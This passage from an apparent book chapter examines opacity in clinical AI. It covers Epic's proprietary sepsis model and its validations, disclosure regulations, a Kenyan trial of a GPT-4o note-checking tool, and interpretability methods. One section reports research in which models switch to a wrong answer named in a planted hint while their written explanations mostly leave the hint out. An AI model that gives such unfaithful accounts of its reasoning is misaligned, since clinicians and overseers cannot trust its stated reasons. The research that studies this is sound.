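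The duty as they describe it requires known facts, and the hospital could establish more of them than the story suggests. If it had kept her record and could still run the software, it could raise the heart rate in the record to what it might have been without the beta-blocker and see whether the score crossed the alert threshold. It could repeat the test with and without her confusion. The hospital could then tell her whether her medication had hidden the danger from the system, though not why the model had learned to discount confusion.

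It could also explain why it had bought the system, how it had tested the system and whether anyone had checked the results for patients who take beta-blockers. None of this would require anyone to understand a neural network. The supplier's refusal to disclose how the system works is a separate obstacle.

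## The Epic sepsis model: a simple model kept from view

Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis system is hypothetical, but hundreds of American hospitals have used a real one whose formula is proprietary. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, built the original version as a logistic regression. The pneumonia researchers could read and correct a model of this type in the 1990s. The main reason outsiders could not read Epic's model was therefore that the company withheld it, which Grote calls corporate concealment.

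Hospitals want early warnings of sepsis because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay. It also describes Epic's model as perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

### What Epic told its customers and the public

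UCHealth, a group of hospitals in Colorado, licensed the model in 2017. An early evaluation there, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had an Epic employee among its authors and described the model in general terms. It reports that Epic fitted a penalized logistic regression to data from three health systems. The inputs included age and other personal details, existing diseases, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. The output was a whole number from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage risk of sepsis.

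A penalized regression has the same form as the pneumonia regression, but the learning algorithm also tries to keep the weights small. In one common version it minimises

error on the training labels + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where each β is a weight and λ determines how much large weights count against the model. The penalty shrinks weights that contribute little, often to zero, which helps to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The finished formula is no harder to read.

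The public therefore knew what type of model it was and what kinds of data it used, but not the weights. Customers also received an information sheet from Epic listing an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the company says in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that they have "complete transparency" into the model. Outsiders could not check that accuracy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* quotes researchers at the University of Michigan, who complained that "only limited information is publicly available about the model's performance" and that nobody had published an independent validation.

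### The test at Michigan

The Michigan researchers could run such a test because their hospital had licensed the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, about halfway between guessing (0.5) and the lowest value in the range on Epic's information sheet.

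The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The table is calculated from the totals that Wong and colleagues (2021) report.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Clinicians who reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 assessments to find one case that developed within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

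An alert is most useful when staff have not already acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which the researchers defined as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients did receive timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients who did not receive antibiotics in time.

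### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. The company also pointed out that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

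The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many sepsis cases, and it was already missing two-thirds. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC. The argument about the 183 patients is better, since earlier treatment might have saved some of them. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each of these patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many resources each response takes and how many other warnings the staff receive.

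Epic also cited hospitals that had reported lower sepsis mortality. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a spokesperson said it had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health, in South Carolina, and by 7% at Yale. Healthcare Innovation gives the Prisma figure as 4%, perhaps because one number is in percentage points and the other is relative to the earlier death rate. Such reductions are hard to attribute to the model, because a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may improve its care in other ways at the same time.

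A randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland provides stronger evidence in Epic's favour. *Epic's sepsis model has conflicting results* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that researchers assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the warning system, and that the warnings were associated with faster antibiotics. So a warning system may speed up treatment in one department even if its model ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital. However, faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths, and some patients who receive them turn out not to need them.

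### Two definitions of sepsis

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about what to predict. No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers have to define it from patient records. Epic had used the diagnoses that hospitals billed for. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. He also said Epic had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

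In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's figure and the team's can both be correct because they measure success at different tasks. A hospital that saw only the AUROC on the information sheet could not tell that it partly measured how well the model predicted which patients doctors would treat and bill for sepsis.

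The definition of sepsis also affected what the model could learn. If the training labels mark sepsis only where a clinician recognised it, patients with unrecognised sepsis are labelled as not having it. The asthma rule similarly came from data that reflected what clinicians had done.

### Did the score follow the doctors?

The model's inputs included antibiotics and other drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order for antibiotics adds 0.8 to the log odds of sepsis. A patient whose other inputs add up to −3.2 has an estimated risk of 4%, below the alert threshold. Her doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The total rises to −2.4 and the estimated risk to 8%, which triggers an alert to consider sepsis. If she meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the alert counts as a correct early warning in a standard test.

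The evaluation in Colorado had already shown signs of this problem. The model's score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first measured lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The evaluation still found the model more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.62.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the idea directly on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They calculated the AUROC from the highest score in each stay three times, using fewer predictions each time. The last calculation used only predictions made before any sign that clinicians had begun to act, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

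| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital therefore looks excellent, poor or useless depending on the time at which the evaluator stops counting its predictions. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria, so most of the early warnings counted in the second row could have come after doctors already suspected sepsis.

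Some of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, personal details and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. This supports the view that the Epic model relied partly on what clinicians were doing.

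An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. A lactate order was the first sign in 47% of cases, and 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, which are groups of tests that a clinician can request together. Some of those orders may have been routine, in which case the last row of the table excludes a few predictions that could still have helped. But there would have to be many such orders for correcting this to raise the AUROC from 0.47 to a useful level.

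The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts rose by 43% during the first wave of Covid-19, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient more than doubled. The patients who remained were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

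### A more accurate model that is harder to read

Epic replaced the model in 2022. According to a company statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), the work began in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

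Version 2 is a different type of model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The learning algorithm builds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the trees before it. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 66 inputs, which Epic selected from 900 candidates.

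Hospitals can also train version 2 on their own patients. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Epic supplied the model's structure, inputs and training settings, and the hospitals fitted it to about 250,000 past visits. Hospitals that do this end up with different rules under the same product name, so one published set of trees would not describe them all. The first version was opaque to outsiders because Epic concealed it, but even if Epic published version 2, most people, including most doctors, could not read its trees.

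The updated model is clearly more accurate than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own patients. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. In the table, clinicians "acted" when they first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

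| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The most important improvement is the small difference between the two AUROC columns, because it suggests that the new model does much more than repeat what doctors already suspect. As with Mia, one hospital's threshold may not suit another. Michigan needs a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% there.

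These results exclude 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available. The hospital therefore had no reliable score in time for those patients.

The alerts were also live, so a doctor could have responded to one by ordering cultures and antibiotics. Those orders could have counted towards the Sepsis-3 definition, which would have made the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

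Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and between 0.85 and 0.94 for two other definitions. For Sepsis-3, it did not fall when the researchers used only predictions from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test.

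Easy comparisons raise the overall AUROC. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so a model can achieve a high AUROC largely by ranking them below the patients whom doctors admitted. Doctors on a ward need the model to distinguish between admitted patients. Among those admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75.

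Tuttle and colleagues also question how researchers score such a model. The model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, or 960 over a ten-day stay, and most studies keep only the highest one for each patient. Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, so the model has fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them. On 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals, near Boston, this method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead scored predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

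This was the general version of the model, without local training, which may explain part of the poor result. Other studies that scored individual predictions found higher AUROCs, such as 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. None of these evaluations established whether version 2 saves lives.

Epic told Wong and colleagues (2026) that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 of the model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The paper also gives Epic's own AUROC for version 2, between 0.83 and 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

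### What publishing the weights would have shown

If Epic had published the original formula, a statistician could have looked up the weight for antibiotics in a minute. A large positive weight would have been the same kind of warning sign that the pneumonia researchers found in their asthma coefficient, and it would have raised the question that Kamran and colleagues answered years later.

The formula would not have shown that the training labels came from billing codes, that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from the clinician's own intervention, or what the model's AUROC was at Michigan. Researchers there could measure the AUROC without the weights because their hospital had both the scores and the patients' records, but a doctor at a hospital without a licence could not have done so.

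Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, argue that transparent development, rather than explanation of a model's outputs, reveals whether the model will work on other patients. The Epic case fits their argument fairly well. Someone who knew how the company had defined sepsis could have predicted that the model might learn doctors' behaviour. An explanation of a single alert might have listed antibiotics among the causes, but a busy doctor could easily have thought that sensible, since patients with infections receive antibiotics.

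Their argument is less convincing if it means that the rule itself does not matter. An auditor can use a description of the data to identify what might have gone wrong, then examine the weights to see whether it did. Both are easy to provide for a regression.

Disclosure to customers was evidently not enough. Epic said they had complete transparency, yet many used the model for years before anyone published an independent test. A hospital may have nobody with the time or training to examine a formula, and one that finds a fault has little reason to tell other hospitals. Researchers also said that the opacity of such algorithms made them difficult to evaluate and improve, according to Duke AI Health's summary of an investigation by the health news site STAT.

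Payments from Epic may also have weakened health systems' incentive to check the model. According to Becker's Hospital Review, STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with a sepsis model from another supplier. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, said that the company had not published the criteria for the payments. Without those criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether a high adoption rate reflects the model's quality.

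### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Companies that withhold their models usually want to protect an investment. Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters, and a rival with the finished weights could copy the result for free. That concern is reasonable, but it is weaker here because Epic told Becker's that it does not charge for the sepsis model. The model presumably benefits the company by making its record system more attractive. A rival would also gain little from copying version 2, whose trees are fitted to the patients of one hospital. Software companies built products around QRISK2 even though its formula was public.

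Protecting an investment could at most justify hiding the weights, but not how the company defined sepsis, which patients it used or how the model performed in each hospital, since none of these would let a rival reproduce the model.

Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a rule they can see. In Burrell's example of spam filters, a spammer who knew which words raised the score would avoid them. Patients have no comparable reason to fake or hide sepsis. A clinician tired of alerts might delay an order that tends to trigger one, but she could learn to do this from experience without seeing the model's weights. Gaming is a more serious concern when a score decides how much money a hospital or patient receives.

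Companies may also cite security, because someone who knew the weights could work out which false laboratory value would suppress a warning. The attacker would still have to change the patient's record, and anyone who could do that could cause harm more directly by altering a drug dose. The argument is stronger for image networks, because someone with the parameters can calculate small changes to a picture that reverse the output.

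Published models can also reveal information about the patients in their training data, and how much they reveal depends on the type of model. The nearest-neighbour method from the pneumonia project stores every training record, so publishing the model would mean publishing the records. A regression that reduces hundreds of thousands of encounters to a short list of weights reveals very little about any one encounter.

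If a company has a good reason for secrecy, it can show the model to a regulator or an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect the company's investment while still letting the reviewer spot a suspicious weight. It would be less useful to researchers who want to compare products in public.

### Rules that require disclosure

American and European lawmakers have responded to concealment in different ways. In the United States, the federal health department certifies electronic health-record software. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, requires certified software to give users facts about any predictive tool that the software's developer supplies, including the tool's purpose, its unsuitable uses, the patients in its training data, the results of tests on other data and the plans for updating it.

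The rule addresses several of the complaints about Epic. A doctor at a hospital with the software could see whether anyone had tested the model elsewhere and with what result. The public does not get this information. The developer must say whether the tool uses certain personal characteristics, such as race, but does not have to reveal the weights or list every input, so the role of antibiotics could stay hidden. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements. Without them, disclosure would again depend largely on what each hospital can negotiate with its supplier.

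A separate American law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, gives developers a reason to explain individual recommendations. Under the Act, some software that supports clinicians' decisions does not count as a medical device, and so does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it meets this condition.

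For a regression, the software could list exactly how much each input contributed to the total, and a doctor could compare the list with the patient's chart. For version 2 of Epic's model, a list of importance scores would leave out how the inputs interact, so it is uncertain how much of the basis for a prediction a doctor could review. Someone responding to an urgent alert may also not have time to study that basis.

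FDA guidance from 2022 treated software that warns clinicians of sepsis as a medical device. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, notes that the agency first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that the tool came from a company other than Epic. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on some software that offers a single recommendation. The condition about independent review remains because it is part of the statute.

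The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of information. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. The supplier must give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. The system must also keep automatic logs, and regulators can demand detailed technical documents. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed applying them to medical devices through the EU's device regulations rather than directly.

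| Rule | Opacity it mainly reduces | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 | Corporate concealment of training data and test results | The weights, the code and the reasons for a particular alert |
| Independent-review condition | Run opacity in the reasons sense | The rule as a whole and the code |
| EU AI Act | Corporate concealment of accuracy and limitations; run opacity in the execution sense, through the logs | The weights and code, except from regulators |

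None of these requirements makes a supplier publish the rule its model follows, so they do little to reduce functional opacity for independent researchers. They also do not ensure that clinicians can use the facts they receive, and the heatmap experiments give some reason to doubt that clinicians can.

### What suppliers publish

European approval has not led suppliers to publish much. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) describes an audit of radiology AI products that carry the CE mark. Fehr and colleagues checked whether the products' public documents contained enough information for people to judge them. Overall scores were often very low, and information was missing on training data, ethical considerations and the limits on where a hospital should use a product. Fehr and colleagues concluded that regulators should make substantive public disclosure compulsory.

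An audit of this kind measures what the public can see. A supplier that gives its customers a full account in private would still score badly, and Epic might have been an example. Scoring products this way is reasonable if the aim is to help patients, researchers and hospitals that have not yet bought a product, but it is a weaker guide to whether existing customers are well informed.

A complete document can also mislead. Epic's information sheet stated an AUROC, so it would have earned credit for reporting performance, but the Michigan researchers later measured a much lower figure. Auditors who count the facts in a document cannot tell whether those facts hold at a particular hospital. Someone has to run the model on that hospital's patients and publish the result, and little in the United States obliges anyone to do so. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that there is no central reporting requirement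 when a patient misses appropriate care because of faulty AI. A hospital that finds its sepsis alerts useless can turn them off, and the next customer may never hear about it.

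## Medical language models: written reasons and hidden computation

Epic's sepsis model gave clinicians a score without a reason. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, can give reasons in plain English with every answer. These reasons often make good medical sense, but in experiments they have frequently left out something that changed the answer, so they are not a reliable record of how the model reached it.

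AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes in 16 Kenyan clinics, is a good example because researchers have tested it in a randomised trial and published many details of how it works.

### A second check in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi rely on clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that follows their work. Whenever an officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore, and red opens a box that the officer must acknowledge before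 going on.

In one case, an officer diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting child aged two and a half. The child's blood test showed a low haemoglobin of 9.9 and unusually small red cells. AI Consult returned a red alert because the diagnosis left out anaemia, and the officer added it.

In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it is unclear whether AI Consult helps patients recover. It did improve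 the officers' notes, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors more often considered diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when officers had the tool.

### The instructions are public, the model is not

Penda's written instructions to GPT-4o, called the prompt, contain a summary of treatment guidelines, definitions of the colours and examples of each. Anyone can read the prompt, but GPT-4o's parameters determine how it responds, so Penda had to test the tool to find out what it would do. Early versions produced too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down.

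Penda's previous system, from 2019, used decision trees that a doctor could follow. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other improvements were also under way. The trees covered only some common conditions. GPT-4o can comment on almost any case, but it lacks the trees' functional transparency.

| Part of AI Consult | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The full text, free |
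| The record software, which decides when to call the model and displays its response | A demonstration copy by agreement, for $700 plus up to $500 a month |
| GPT-4o | Paid use through OpenAI's servers, but not the parameters |

The record software can fail independently of the model. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert triggered another call to GPT-4o, sometimes before the officer had finished typing, which could set off a series of inappropriate red alerts. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Reading the prompt would have revealed neither fault, but someone with the demonstration copy might have found the first.

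Penda keeps the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 calls a day, so it has a better record of each run than many hospitals do. In the earlier study, however, the software did not yet record whether officers acknowledged alerts. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts, and nobody could establish whether the officer had seen them.

### Why reasons look like a record of the run

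The alert about the anaemic child contained a sound medical argument, which the officer could check against the blood test. But the argument could be sound without being faithful, that is, without describing how GPT-4o had arrived at "red".

The same child had tested negative for a streptococcus that often causes bacterial tonsillitis. The alert did not include this result, and the officer kept the diagnosis. Other bacteria can cause tonsillitis, so the diagnosis may have been reasonable. But the written reason doesn't show whether the negative test influenced the model's output.

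To write each word, a language model runs its network on the text so far, computes a score for every possible next word and selects one. It adds that word to the text and repeats the process. The reader sees the selected words but not the calculations behind them, which can involve billions of parameters. If GPT-4o writes the colour before the reason, which is the order in which Korom and colleagues list them, the written reason cannot have influenced the colour.

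Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The network then computes the answer from both the original question and this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the result. But the network may rely largely on the question, in which case the reasoning makes little difference, even if it reads well and looks very much like a record of the computation. Training can encourage this because it can reward a correct answer whether or not the written steps led to it.

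### Hints that the reasons leave out

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to add something to the question that should be irrelevant, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran this test on three leading models of 2025, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a hint that named a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

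| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost none |

Without a hint, GPT-5 got eight questions wrong. So at least 66 of the 74 wrong choices it made with a hint were new, and random variation between runs is very unlikely to account for so many. Someone who read only the explanations would usually have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no mention of the hint. The researchers used software to search for such mentions. It may have missed subtle ones, but they found no errors in its results when they checked some of the explanations by hand.

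The hint was unusually forceful because it claimed to give the correct answer. A weaker cue had little effect. When the right answer to every worked example before a question was B, the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that matched each step of a model's reasoning, then ran the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The paper treats this as evidence that the answers often did not depend on the stated reasons. This evidence is weaker than the results with hints because, as with the input tests on DeepMind's kidney-injury model, deleting one finding may change nothing if others support the same answer.

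The deletions lowered overall accuracy by between one and five percentage points. The paper also states that they improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. There were far fewer wrong answers to begin with, so the larger share was a smaller number of answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the hint slightly biases the reasoning and the effect builds up over many sentences. For example, a hint of "thyroid disease" might lead a model to write more about a patient's tiredness and less about her blood loss. Each sentence would contribute to the answer, so the reasoning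 would be a partly accurate account of how the model reached it. To test for this, the researchers restart the reasoning at different points, generate many continuations and see where the answers begin to shift.

This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning. It is less reassuring for a doctor, because the doctor needs to know that the emphasis on tiredness came from the hint rather than the patient.

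A clinical officer's diagnosis could act as a hint in AI Consult, because the model receives it with the notes. If the tool tended to agree with the officer, it would catch fewer mistakes. However, the experiment used different models and a much more obvious cue, and GPT-4o often disagreed with the officers. At the start of the earlier study, 45% of visits by officers with the tool produced a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the notes. The danger is greatest when the model wrongly agrees, because a green tick gives the officer no reason to look again.

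### What a clinical officer can check

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was treating a four-month-old boy for what she thought was a cold when a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that she heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. It didn't matter whether the alert faithfully described GPT-4o's computation, because it cited a fast heart rate that she could see in the record and suggested a test she could do at once.

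Officers were poorer judges of the tool's advice in general. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 and partly followed 573. The panel considered 716 of their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Some officers may have been busy or had information that was not in the notes, but a written reason was evidently not enough to make them accept good advice.

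In the earlier study, doctors who reviewed the notes found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits whose last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% when it was red. The colour therefore helps to indicate the risk of error, but a green tick does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the percentages are uncertain.

### The same question, asked again

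One officer in the earlier study complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". The notes may have changed between calls, since each finished field adds information, and Penda was revising the prompt during the first month. A language model can also give different answers to the same question.

*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) measured this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. The researchers ran it five times with identical settings on questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care would die within 24 hours. They used two sets of questions, and either gave the model selected parts of the record or let it search for evidence. Its overall score barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but its scores on individual questions were much less stable. Depending on the question set and the method, it earned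 the same score in all five runs on 70.5% to 84.5% of the questions, and any two runs differed on an average of 8% to 20% of them.

Some answers get better and others get worse, so the changes cancel out in the average. A hospital that saw only the average would think the model almost perfectly consistent, even though some patients would be getting worse answers.

A model can vary the wording of its answers without changing their medical content. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models gave the same text on only 11% to 26% of repeated queries, but that the meaning stayed close, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97. But such scores can miss important differences. For example, two long answers might be nearly identical except for recommending 5 and 50 milligrams of the same drug.

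### Why the answers change

The most familiar cause is deliberate. A language model usually selects each word at random, with better-scoring words more likely. If zᵢ is the score of word i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose GPT-4o has to choose between "red", with a score of 2.0, and "yellow", with 1.8. At a temperature of 1, it would write "red" 55% of the time. Penda used a temperature of 0.1, which raises this to 88%. One officer in eight would still get "yellow" for exactly the same notes. If the scores were 2.0 and 1.0, "yellow" would appear about once in 22,000 queries. A low temperature therefore removes most of the variation in clear cases and much less in borderline ones, where a second opinion is most useful.

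*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* recommends measures such as running the model several times and taking the majority answer. With three runs, the chance of "yellow" in this example falls from 12% to about 4%. Majority voting makes the output more consistent but not more correct, and it triples the cost, which was about four US cents per patient in the trial.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always selects the word with the highest score. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites work by Atil and others, who found that accuracy varied between runs of models configured to be deterministic. One possible cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get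 0.8, the total rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a network does billions of additions, and a server may group them differently when it is handling more requests. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and it then chooses every later word based on a different text.

The third cause is that a company can replace or adjust the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and a hospital that uses it over the internet may not notice. This resembles the mammography upgrade in Scotland, except that each X-ray image there included the machine's software version.

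It is unclear which version of GPT-4o the Kenyan trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues call it the "May 2025 release", but the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes the model in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, as GPT-4o from August 2024. The date in the trial report may be a mistake, or the model may have changed after enrolment started.

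A hospital can check for unannounced model updates by regularly submitting the same set of invented patient cases. Because answers vary even without an update, it has to compare the change over time with the ordinary variation between runs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check whether health answers depend on how people access a model. The researchers ran each question three times in each access mode. For lists, such as the web pages an answer cites, they divided the number of items two runs shared by the total number of distinct items across both runs. They compared the average overlap within each mode with the overlap between modes. If a hospital found that two runs from the same day shared 80% of their recommendations, but runs from March and April shared only 50%, it would have good reason to ask the supplier what had changed.

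### Looking for features inside the network

Since written reasons can be unfaithful, some researchers study the network's internal activity directly. They can record how strongly each unit responds to a question or an image, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Glyph* (2026) describes this problem in models trained on clinical data and uses a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-scale model that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned patterns, called features. In one version,

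z = TopK(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the recorded activity and z holds the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b until the reconstruction x̂ is as close as possible to x. *Glyph* has 8,192 features. Ideally, each corresponds to a single medical concept that a person can name.

An invented example shows how a sparse autoencoder can recover a concept that no single unit represents, and how it can fail. Suppose a network has two units but represents three concepts: anaemia as the activity (1, 0), infection as (0, 1) and dehydration as (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with three features can recover dehydration because it is trained to use few features, and it can reconstruct (0.7, 0.7) with one feature instead of two. But a patient with moderate anaemia and a moderate infection would produce the same activity,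 and the autoencoder would wrongly identify it as dehydration.

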